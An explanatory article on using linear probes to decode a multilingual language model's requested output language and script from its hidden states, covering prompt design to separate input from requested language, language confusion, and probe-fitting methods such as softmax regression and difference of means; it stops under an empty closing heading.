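# Reading the requested output language and script from a language model's hidden states with a linear probe

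## Languages, scripts and linear probes

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages that can take a prompt in one language and reply in another. To do this, it must represent the language and script of the reply in its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover this information from the hidden states, often before the model has produced any of its answer. Probes for language tend to work well. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports classification accuracy above 90% in six multilingual models, at every layer after the initial embedding. It is less clear what this accuracy shows about how a model arrives at its output language.

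### One prompt on its way through a model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt such as "Answer in Hindi: what is the capital of France?" into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually get one token each, but text in other scripts can be split into smaller pieces. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that Llama-2-13B's tokenizer has single tokens for characters of Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi, whereas newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's break them into byte-level pieces, which are parts of the code a computer uses to store one character.

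The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studies Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. If each word and punctuation mark in the example prompt counts as one token, the prompt has eleven tokens, and a 24-layer model computes 264 hidden states for it.

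Each layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector rather than overwriting it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals. The hidden state after layer ten is therefore the original token vector plus everything the ten layers have added.

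In these models, attention passes information to each position only from earlier tokens. If a prompt begins with "Answer in Hindi" and then asks about France, the hidden state at "France" can hold information about the requested language, but the hidden state at "Answer" cannot, because "Hindi" comes after it. If the request came at the end, none of the hidden states for the question would reflect it. The last position before the reply can draw on the entire prompt, so it is a natural place to apply a probe.

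The final layer is followed by the unembedding, a matrix with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix with the last hidden state gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the output distribution. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one from among the likely ones, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

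The finished text shows only the token picked from each next-token distribution, not the other candidates. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the candidates in Qwen3-8B at points where they included a token from another language. That token ranked first in just over half of these cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the hidden states of a middle layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) uses it at each layer and adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. A known weakness, which Barez and colleagues point out, is that middle layers may represent information in a form that the unembedding does not fit.

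### Language and script

A script is a writing system, and it varies independently of language. The same answer to the example question can look like this:

| Language | Script | "The capital of France is Paris." |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | फ़्रांस की राजधानी पेरिस है। |
| Hindi | Latin | France ki rajdhani Paris hai. |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | Главни град Француске је Париз. |
| Serbian | Latin | Glavni grad Francuske je Pariz. |
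| Mandarin | Simplified characters | 法国的首都是巴黎。 |
| Mandarin | Traditional characters | 法國的首都是巴黎。 |

Serbian has two standard spellings, and a reader can convert one into the other almost letter by letter. Hindi is written in Latin letters mostly in informal typing, and many words have several spellings. Simplified and Traditional Chinese share many characters, including seven of the eight in the sentence above. A test that only checks whether a character is Chinese cannot distinguish the two.

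One script can also serve many languages. English, Spanish and romanized Hindi all use Latin letters, and Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari. Srivastav could score English-to-Chinese output by counting Chinese characters, but because English and Spanish share a script, he needed a program that identifies languages from their words for that pair.

The script margin summarizes a model's output distribution as the log-odds that the next token begins in one script rather than another, with probabilities summed over all tokens of each script. If Devanagari tokens have a total probability of 0.90 and Latin tokens 0.09, the odds are ten to one and the margin is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. Gurgurov and colleagues use the change in this margin to measure how far one component of a model moves the output towards either script. The margin cannot separate English from romanized Hindi,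 because both use Latin script. The most probable next token may not separate them either, because "France" can begin a sentence in both.

Users can request a language without specifying a script. If a user writes "Answer in Hindi", most readers would expect Devanagari, but a user who has typed the whole conversation in Latin letters may well want the reply in Latin letters too. Some test prompts specify the script explicitly. A prompt template in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) has one slot for the language of the question and another for its script, and a separate line specifies the script of the answer.

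### Input, requested and produced language

Suppose a user types "Answer in Hindi: Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." This exchange involves three languages. The input language, in which the user wrote the content of the prompt, is German. The requested language, also called the target language, is Hindi. The produced language, which is the language of the reply, is English. The reply names the correct city but is not in the requested language.

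The instruction also has a language, here English, which can differ from all the others. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, give the example of an employee who writes an instruction in Spanish, attaches an English email thread and wants a Chinese summary for colleagues in China. Their benchmark covers all 27 combinations of instruction, content and response language in English, Spanish and Chinese, with 2,430 test items for each of 20 models. Changing the requested language affected performance much more than changing the language of the instruction or the content. This is some reason to treat the requested language as a separate variable rather than as part of a general "multilingual" condition.

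A request for an output language can also be implicit. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguish a user who writes in Korean and expects a Korean reply from one who writes in English and adds "Respond in French". In the implicit case, the input and requested languages are the same, so a classifier that sorts such prompts perfectly may be detecting only the language of the question.

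When a model complies with a language request, the requested and produced languages are the same, so a probe that predicts one from the hidden states also predicts the other. The two differ only when the model answers in the wrong language, which makes these failures especially useful for determining which one the probe has detected.

### Language confusion

Marchisio and colleagues gave the name "language confusion" to output in a language other than the one the user asked for or could expect from the context. An Arabic prompt may get a reply entirely in English, a reply with some lines in English, or an Arabic reply with a stray English word. Bilingual people often mix languages on purpose, and a model that does the same in reply to them is not making this error. Here the term also covers errors of script, such as Devanagari in reply to a request for romanized Hindi.

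Newer models still have this problem. Zhan and colleagues tested 20 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that they kept to the requested language in about 90% of responses on average. The scoring was strict: "Room 327" in a Chinese answer counted as a failure because "Room" is English.

When a model replies in the wrong language, a developer cannot tell from the text what went wrong. The hidden states may never have encoded the requested language, or they may have encoded it and later layers still produced English. These two faults would probably need different repairs. The usual remedies are better prompts and further training, and Srivastav observes that these can work without revealing how the model represents the choice of language. A reading of the hidden states might distinguish the two faults, provided that it measures what it appears to measure.

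### What a linear probe is, and why it is linear

To build a probe for the requested language, a researcher collects prompts whose requested language is known, runs them through the model and stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the language from the stored vectors and tests it on prompts not used in training. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. To distinguish Hindi from English, for example, it chooses Hindi if the sum is above zero and English if it is below. With more than two languages, it computes a sum for each and chooses the language with the largest. The model's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

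Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes under the name "linear classifier probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which applied them to image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system to measure its temperature without changing it.

We use a probe as weak as a linear one because we want to know whether the information is in a form that is easy to use. Its mere presence is close to trivial, since the word "Hindi" is in the prompt, the model computes its hidden states from the prompt, and a powerful enough classifier could probably recover some trace of the word from almost any layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as raw computer code. The printout contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person on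 the savannah could only act on the photograph in time.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. A probe can only solve the control task by memorising. On the real task, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random labels, they reached 71.2% and 92.8%. The neural network had far more capacity to learn a task from scratch, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. But the linear probe also memorised many of the random labels, so simplicity alone does not make a probe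 trustworthy.

Some argue against preferring weak probes because the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains, as Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. This argument is sound if the aim is to measure the total amount of information. But a good estimate of that total would not show whether the request for Hindi is in a readily usable form, which is more useful to know when studying output language.

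Another advantage of a linear probe is that its weights form a vector with the same number of dimensions as the hidden state, which defines a direction in the space of hidden states. A probe that separates Hindi from English gives a language direction, and one that separates Devanagari from Latin letters within one language gives a script direction. Researchers can add such a direction to a hidden state or remove it, which would be much harder with the nonlinear boundary of a neural network probe.

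### Decoding, matching and control

A correct classification raises three questions about the model. The first is whether the probe decodes the requested language itself or instead picks up the input language, the script or the word "Hindi" a few tokens earlier.

The second question is whether the probe's reading matches the model's output distribution. The unembedding and the probe both compute weighted sums of the hidden state, but the unembedding's weights are trained to predict tokens and the probe's to classify prompts, so the two can disagree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares a probe with vocabulary-based decoding on the same hidden states and finds that the decoding favours English even where the probe assigns English much less probability. A probe could likewise assign Hindi a probability near 1 while the most probable next token is "The".

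The third question is whether the decoded information controls the language and script of the output. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and that this doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe finds. A hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a language direction to the hidden states while the model generates text and checks whether the reply changes language. In ablation, the researcher removes a direction or silences a component of the model to see whether the output depended on it. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, an activation from a run on "Answer in Hindi: what is the capital of France?" can be copied into a run on the same prompt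 with "English" in place of "Hindi". If the model then answers the second prompt in Hindi, the copied activation carried information that the model uses to select its output language.

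## Building prompts that separate the requested language from the input language

How a researcher can interpret a probe depends on the labels of its training prompts. Suppose the researcher collects 100 questions in English and 100 in Hindi, each calling for an answer in its own language. The labels "English input" and "Hindi input" would fit the two groups as well as "English requested" and "Hindi requested". A probe that only detects Devanagari characters in the question would score 100%. Testing it on more prompts of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the input and requested languages would still match.

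### Crossing inputs and requests

The solution is to vary the input and the request independently. The design starts with 100 questions, each written in English, in Hindi in Devanagari and in Hindi in Latin letters ("What is the capital of France?", "फ़्रांस की राजधानी क्या है?" and "France ki rajdhani kya hai?"). Pairing every version with a request for an answer in each of the same three forms gives nine cells of 100 prompts each, or 900 prompts. The request matches the input in three cells (300 prompts) and differs in six (600 prompts).

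A probe that reads only the input is right on all 300 matched prompts and wrong on the other 600, so it scores one third on the whole grid. Training on the whole grid would not help it, because each input occurs equally often with each request and therefore gives no clue to the request. Other shortcuts produce other scores:

| What the probe reads | Matched cells | Mismatched cells | Whole grid |
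|---|---|---|---|
| Input language and script | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Requested language, but not script | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Requested script, but not language | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Requested language and script | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two shortcuts that score 67% make different errors. A probe that reads only the requested language confuses the two forms of Hindi, while a probe that reads only the requested script confuses English with romanized Hindi.

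The grid works only if the nine versions of a question are equivalent. When Zhan and colleagues built their benchmark of 27 language combinations, they kept names, dates and room numbers constant and checked by hand that changing the language of one part of the prompt did not change the correct answer. They rewrote or removed items that failed this check.

Even 100% accuracy on the whole grid does not prove that a probe ignores the input, as Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. In a simpler grid with only English and Hindi, *T* is 1 if the request is for Hindi and 0 if it is for English, and *N* is 1 if the input is Hindi and 0 if it is English. A probe with the score *T* + 0.4*N* gives 0 or 0.4 to requests for English and 1 or 1.4 to requests for Hindi. A threshold of 0.7 classifies every prompt correctly, yet changing only the input moves the score 40% as far as changing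 only the request. To detect this, the researcher has to hold the request constant, change the input and measure how far the score moves.

Klein found large effects of this kind in probes for other concepts. One set of probes scored the service in restaurant reviews, and in 90% of the training reviews the opinion of the food agreed with the opinion of the service. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edits moved the service score by between 54% and 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although all the probes were about equally accurate. When food and service were uncorrelated in the training data, the average shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Balancing the training data therefore removed most of the systematic error, but the edits still moved the scores of individual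 reviews up or down.

A probe can rely on a correlation that exists only in its training sample. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but Klein's probes for negative sentiment relied on it when the training sample linked it to sentiment. Similarly, if most training prompts request output in the language they are written in, a probe for the requested language can rely on the input language, even if users often write in one language and ask for another.

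### Naming a language without requesting it

Even with the grid, every prompt that requests Hindi contains the word "Hindi", so a probe could succeed by detecting that word. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) calls this problem "keyword contamination" in studies of emotion. If the texts about fear all contain "afraid", a probe may have found only the word. *AIPsy-Affect* therefore uses 96 short scenes that convey emotions without naming them. In six models, probes still detected the presence of emotion perfectly, but they became 1–7% less accurate at sorting the scenes into eight categories. The loss could be larger or smaller for languages.

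One control is to mention a language that the user does not want. "Answer in English: how many people speak Hindi?" names both languages but requests only English. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), which studies a small model trained on Python code, applies a similar control systematically. For each of 58 Python keywords and built-in functions, it has 50 prompts in which the word appears without its usual role, for example "break" inside a comment or as part of a variable name.

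Another method is to name two languages and swap their roles, as in "Translate from French into Hindi" and "Translate from Hindi into French". A probe that only detects which languages are named cannot distinguish these prompts. But the text to be translated is in French in one and Hindi in the other, so a probe could still get the answer by choosing the named language that the text is not in. Using a passage written in English avoids this, as in "This passage was first published in French. Summarize it in Hindi." The scoring must also treat the two roles separately. For translation prompts, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* pools the source and target languages into one "task-relevant" category, which is suitable for studying whether models pass through English but would be too coarse here.

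Negation is a harder case because the model may misinterpret a prompt whose label is clear, such as "Answer in Hindi, not in French". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question was negated, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" They did not test language requests. If a model makes the same mistake with "not in French", a probe that outputs "French" may be accurately reflecting the model's error. The researcher should therefore check the model's replies to these prompts before counting the probe as wrong.

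Writing the same request in several languages helps separate its meaning from its wording. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) lists equivalents of "Respond in English", including the German "Antworten Sie auf Englisch" and the Chinese "用英语回答", which shares no characters with the English version. A researcher can train a probe on requests written in English and test it on requests written in Chinese.

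A prompt can also leave out the language's name. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, gave models five sentences with their translations, marked only "Q" and "A", followed by a sixth sentence to translate. The model had to infer the target language from the examples. For comparison, they replaced the translations with correct ones in various other languages, which preserved the meaning but removed the information about the target language. The original prompts still offer a probe a shortcut, because their examples contain text in the target language. A description such as "Reply in the main language of Bollywood films" contains neither the language's name nor a sample of it. Every version has some surface clues, so a probe is more convincing if it works across several.

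### Separating script from language

Requests for Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters differ in script but not in language. A researcher can train a probe on these two classes and test it, without retraining, on requests for Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. The probe should succeed on Serbian if it has learned to distinguish Latin from other scripts, and fail if it has learned something specific to Hindi.

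A probe could pass this test by detecting the phrase "in Latin letters", which would occur in both languages' requests. The Serbian prompts therefore need different wording, such as "in the alphabet that English uses". Mandarin is a further check. A probe that distinguishes Latin from non-Latin script should perform at chance when separating requests for Simplified characters from requests for Traditional ones, since neither is Latin.

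Serbian and Mandarin are also convenient because software can convert text between each language's two scripts by fixed rules. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) uses such software to produce reference texts in both scripts for each language. But a pair of Hindi sentences may differ in spelling choices as well as script.

Even if the probe succeeds on Serbian, it may not identify particular scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues built a script direction from Hindi and Arabic and found that it could switch output to Latin from Cyrillic and other scripts they had not used to build it. Reversing the direction moved Polish towards Cyrillic but Indonesian towards Thai. They conclude that the direction encodes a coarse distinction between Latin and non-Latin script.

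### Requests that users leave unstated

The prompts so far have mostly stated the output language, but real users who mix languages rarely do. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 335 conversations in mixed Korean and English from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Only 45 (about 13%) specified the language of the answer, and many of those were translation requests.

Oh and colleagues built a benchmark of such prompts in two forms. In the simple form, one language supplies the grammar of the sentence and the other a few noun phrases, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", a question about warm-up sets before exercise. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language, and most readers would expect the answer in it. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o insert the noun phrases into questions written in one language. Six native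 speakers, three of English and three of Korean, then marked the language they would expect a reply in. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of the speakers agreed, which left 258 prompts with English as the matrix language and 279 with Korean.

The complex form has an instruction in one language and a longer text in the other. The expected language depends on the task. A user who asks in Korean for an explanation of an English article probably wants the explanation in Korean, but a user who asks in Korean for corrections to an English draft wants a response in English. Each instruction appears both before and after the text, so that its position does not reveal the expected language. After a similar check by native speakers, this part had 1,110 prompts.

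Oh and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which replied in the expected language in 61–86% of the simple cases and 58–68% of the complex ones. All five were nearly perfect when given an explicit instruction about which language to use. They could write both languages, so the difficulty was working out which one the user expected.

Most of the errors were answers in the other language when users expected English. When English sentences contained Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time, but when Chinese sentences contained English phrases, it answered in Chinese 99% of the time. Indonesian showed the same pattern even though it uses Latin letters, so an unfamiliar script cannot be the whole explanation.

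Replies to the English-matrix prompts were more likely to be in Korean when the prompt had a larger share of Korean characters or ended with a Korean word. The language of the first word had no comparable effect. Asking models to decide on a language before answering did not reliably help. Over 92% of replies were in the language the model had chosen in its reasoning, so most of these errors arose when the model chose the language, before it wrote the answer. Further training on about 1,100 pairs of preferred and rejected replies raised one model's score on the simple English-matrix prompts by eight or nine percentage points.

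These results make implicit prompts a demanding test for a probe. In the question about warm-up sets, the expected language is English but the last word is Korean. A probe trained on explicit requests might output "English" because the model inferred the user's expectation, or "Korean" because the model relied on the last word. The test set needs prompts with each combination of expected language, final word and share of each script. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by relying on the same superficial features as the model. The labels should come from human judgments, as they did in this benchmark, because the prompts don't specify the expected language.

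### Where to take the reading

The last prompt token is usually the best position for studying a request. It comes before the answer, so its hidden state cannot encode the output language merely because the model has already started writing in it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that hidden states from before the first output token can predict behaviour that appears several tokens into a reply. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied the hidden state at the last token of a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese one. When they did this in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the model translated the right word, "lemon", but into Italian rather than Chinese.

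The prompts should end the same way wherever possible. In chat models, the software normally adds a marker after the user's message to open the reply, so this marker is the last token of all 900 prompts. If there is no marker, each prompt can end with a fixed cue instead. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which looks for signs of false answers in mixed Hindi and English, includes an "Answer:" cue in every prompt.

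Prompt length can still reveal the requested language and script, because "in Hindi, in Latin letters" is longer than "in English". In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the number of prompt tokens alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming task. Giving every request the same number of tokens removes this clue.

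At generated tokens, the hidden state includes a representation of the text the model has already written. Once the first word is फ़्रांस, a probe can identify Devanagari from that word alone. Such a probe can track the language of a reply as it develops, but its success is weak evidence that the model registered the request. Lasnier and colleagues faced a related problem, because the word that best reveals the target language may not be the first one in a translation. They fed the model the correct translation one token at a time, once after the normal examples and once after the examples in other languages, and chose the position where the two next-token distributions differed most. They used this position to study parts of the model, but a probe placed there could often identify the language from several words already in the translation.

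Averaging hidden states over a generated answer introduces another difference, because the input language can change the answer's length even when the output language is the same. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models for answers in English. The answers averaged 428 words when the question was in English and 268 when it was in Norwegian.

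Hidden states averaged over the prompt mostly reflect the input. The prompt "What is the capital of France? Answer in Hindi." has eleven positions if each word and punctuation mark is one token, and only the last two can hold information about the request for Hindi. An average gives most of the weight to the other nine. If the request came first, far more positions could reflect it, so the probe's reading may change with word order even if the model treats the two prompts alike. Averages suit studies of the language or script a sentence is written in, and Gurgurov and colleagues used them for this.

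### Choosing labels when the model fails

The requested language is the right label for testing whether the model has registered an instruction, and the produced language is right for predicting what the model will write, for example to warn a developer before the reply appears. Srivastav used a third label, the language of a sentence, to find his language axis. With Chinese prompts and no intervention, 89% of the characters in his Qwen model's output were Chinese, so even the input and produced languages did not match completely.

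Models differ in how often they respond in the requested language. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) reports that LLaMA3.1-8B did so 58% of the time and Aya-expanse-32B 96%. At these rates, a grid of 900 prompts would produce about 378 failures for LLaMA3.1-8B and 36 for Aya-expanse-32B.

Failures, where the model answers in a language other than the one requested, are worth keeping because they are the only cases that can show whether a probe has learned the requested or the produced language. They are of little use for measuring answer quality. If a model is asked for Hindi and answers in English, there is no valid output to evaluate, as Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*.

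Discarding failures also unbalances the grid. Suppose a model ignores the request in half of the 600 mismatched prompts and replies in the language and script of the input. Discarding these 300 failures leaves 600 prompts, half of them matched. A probe that reads only the input would then score 50% instead of 33%.

Failures can also show where the process went wrong. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, compared correct replies from Llama3-8B with replies that slipped into English, and found that the two differed in the last few layers. Locating this difference required the failed replies as well as the correct ones.

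Failures are more informative when the input, the request and the reply all differ in language or script. For example, the input might be English and the request for romanized Hindi. If the model replies in English, a probe reading of "English" could reflect either the input or the coming reply. If the model replies in Devanagari, a reading of "English" suggests the probe is tracking the input, "romanized Hindi" the request, and "Devanagari" the reply. Such cases may be rare, so it is worth recording all three labels for every prompt from the start.

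## Fitting the probe and ruling out simpler explanations

Once every prompt has a stored hidden state and a label, the researcher finds the probe's weights. Studies of language and script have used softmax regression, the difference between two class means, and a selected principal component. All of these methods produce a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, but their weights can differ even when fitted to the same data, so they can classify the same prompt differently.

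### Softmax regression

Softmax regression gives each class *k* a vector of weights, *w*ₖ, and a constant, *b*ₖ. It computes a score for each class from the hidden state *h*, then turns the scores into probabilities in the same way that a language model turns its logits into probabilities:

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

If a prompt scores 2 for Hindi in Devanagari, 1 for romanized Hindi and 0 for English, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

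Training looks for the weights with the lowest cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p* for the correct class. If the user in this example asked for Devanagari, the prompt's loss is 0.41. If the user asked for romanized Hindi, it is 1.41. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, *λ*:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*(correct class of prompt *i*) + *λ* Σₖ ‖*w*ₖ‖²

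*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* trains a probe of this type on 5,000 sentences in each of five languages. Training ran for at most three passes through the data and could stop early, which also limits how closely a probe fits its training examples.

The weights for one class mean little on their own, because adding the same vector to every *w*ₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researcher gets a language direction by subtracting the English weights from the Hindi weights. With only two classes, the formula reduces to the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), applied to the difference between the two scores.

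Softmax regression becomes unreliable when the training data are few enough for a linear classifier to separate them perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, scaling up the separating weights always reduces the loss, so they keep growing during training. Their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and that direction depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary.

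### Difference of means

A simpler method takes the average hidden state of each class and subtracts one from the other. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced it as the "mass-mean probe" in a study of how models represent true and false statements. If *r* is the difference between the class means and *m* is the mean of the training data, the probability that a state *x* belongs to the first class is

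*p* = σ(*r* · (*x* − *m*)).

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and averaged (2, 1) for Hindi requests and (0, 1) for English requests. With equal numbers of each, *r* = (2, 0) and *m* = (1, 1). For the state (1.5, 3), *x* − *m* is (0.5, 2), so the score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.0 and the probability of Hindi is σ(1.0) = 0.73. If there were twice as many Hindi prompts as English, *m* would move towards the Hindi mean and the probe would choose English too often. Setting *m* to the midpoint between the two class means avoids this.

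The figure of 0.73 depends on the units. If every coordinate were ten times larger, the score would be 100 and the probability almost exactly 1, but the classification would be the same. Real models differ in scale by much more than this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance of a coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Researchers should therefore calibrate the sigmoid's output before treating it as a measure of confidence.

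The probe in the example gives the second coordinate no weight because both classes have the same mean there. This is a mistake if the two coordinates are correlated within each class. Suppose that, within each class, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because longer prompts raise both. The state (1.5, 3) is 2 above average on the second coordinate, so its first coordinate would typically be 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for a request for English and 3.6 for a request for Hindi. The actual value of 1.5 is much closer to 1.6, so the prompt is probably a request for English.

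Fisher's linear discriminant accounts for these correlations by multiplying *r* by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹. Here the weights become (5.6, −4.4) and the score becomes −6.1, so the probability of Hindi falls from 0.73 to 0.002. Softmax regression finds the same direction with unlimited data if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

Sadeghi and Becker connect the two methods with a family of directions, each proportional to (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹*r*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The direction is close to Fisher's discriminant when *λ* is small and close to *r* when *λ* is large. The discriminant is the better classifier on data similar to the training data, but its correction depends on correlations that may not hold in other data. For this reason, *The Geometry of Truth* applies the correction only when the test data come from the same dataset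 as the training data.

### A selected principal component

Srivastav instead used principal component analysis to find his language axis. He took hidden states for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, subtracted their mean *μ*, and computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. For each of the first 150 components, he calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two language means divided by the standard deviation within a language. He used the component with the largest absolute *d* as the axis. The position of a hidden state *h* along it is (*h* − *μ*) · *a*, where *a* is a vector of length 1 in the axis's direction.

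This procedure uses the language labels only to choose among components, and no component has to match the difference between languages. It misses the language direction if that direction is not among the first 150 components, and it finds only part of the direction if the difference is spread over several components. The two-coordinate example illustrates the second problem. The table gives the accuracy each method would reach with normally distributed states, equal numbers of each request and unlimited training data. The weights are scaled so that the first is 1.

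| Method | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression or Fisher's discriminant | (1, −0.8) | 95% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 84% |
| Component with the largest Cohen's *d* | (1, −1.8) | 80% |

The selected component is likely to do better when language is the main source of variation in the data, as it may be for English and Chinese sentences, because one of the first components would then lie close to *r*.

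### Normalisation and sample size

Because hidden states also differ in scale between layers, researchers often normalise them before fitting a probe. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a hidden state's own coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* uses it to keep differences in scale from affecting the comparison of layers. Klein instead standardised each coordinate across the training examples. Without normalisation, regularisation penalises probes more heavily on layers with smaller coordinates. If one layer's coordinates are ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger.

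The means and standard deviations should come from the training prompts alone, so that no information from the test prompts enters the probe. Standardisation changes the difference-of-means probe, because it divides each coordinate's weight by that coordinate's variance. To steer with *r*, a researcher should compute it from the original hidden states.

Barring coincidences such as duplicate points, a linear classifier in 2,048 dimensions can fit any two-way labelling of up to 2,049 points. It could therefore classify all 900 prompts in the grid of inputs and requests perfectly even if the labels were random, so accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the hidden states encode the requested language or script. A covariance matrix estimated from 900 prompts in 2,048 dimensions also has no inverse, which is why Sadeghi and Becker need the term *λI*.

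The difference of means requires no matrix inverse and can work with far fewer examples. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* uses 50 examples per script to probe Whisper, a speech-recognition model, for Cyrillic and Latin Serbian and for Simplified and Traditional Chinese. The number of examples needed depends on how well the prompts match. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions from prompts that announced a test and prompts that did not. When the task inside the prompts was identical, a single task gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). On another dataset, whose texts varied, the cosine was 0.14.

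### Splitting the data and choosing settings

The grid contains nine versions of every question, and all nine should go in the same part of the split. If the researcher divides the 900 prompts at random, the English version of the question about France that requests Hindi may be in the training set while the Hindi version with the same request is in the test set. A probe could then succeed partly by recognising this combination of topic and request. Klein kept all versions of a restaurant review together for the same reason. A suitable split would use 60 questions (540 prompts) for training, 20 (180 prompts) for choosing settings and 20 (180 prompts) for the final test. The margin of error should be based on the 20 test questions, because the 180 test prompts are not independent.

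Researchers need the separate set for choosing settings because, among 24 layers and several penalties, some combination will do well by luck. Overall accuracy may not be the best criterion for choosing them. Klein trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, in data where gender matched the stereotype 90% of the time. With the most accurate probe for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the gender in a biography moved the score by 22% of the gap between the two occupations. When Klein instead chose the probe that did best on cases that contradicted the stereotype, the shift fell to 13%. Removing gender directions before training reduced it to 3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For language requests, the corresponding criterion is accuracy on prompts where the input and requested languages differ.

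### One joint label or two separate probes

The researcher can train one probe on the three classes of request in the grid (English, Hindi in Devanagari and romanized Hindi) or train separate probes for language and script. If the probes are separate, the language probe could rely partly on script, because the grid contains no requests for English in Devanagari and every request for Devanagari is therefore a request for Hindi. To prevent this, the researcher can train the language probe only on requests for Latin letters and the script probe only on requests for Hindi.

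Subtracting a joint probe's weights for English from its weights for romanized Hindi gives a language direction, and subtracting its weights for romanized Hindi from those for Hindi in Devanagari gives a script direction. But a joint probe cannot predict a combination that was missing from training. If the training data include Serbian only in Cyrillic, it has no class for Serbian in Latin letters, whereas separate probes can still predict "Serbian" and "Latin". Separate probes work well in such cases only if script has a similar effect on hidden states in every language. The researcher can check this by measuring the cosine similarity between a script direction computed from Hindi and one computed from Serbian.

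### Comparing the probe with the words alone

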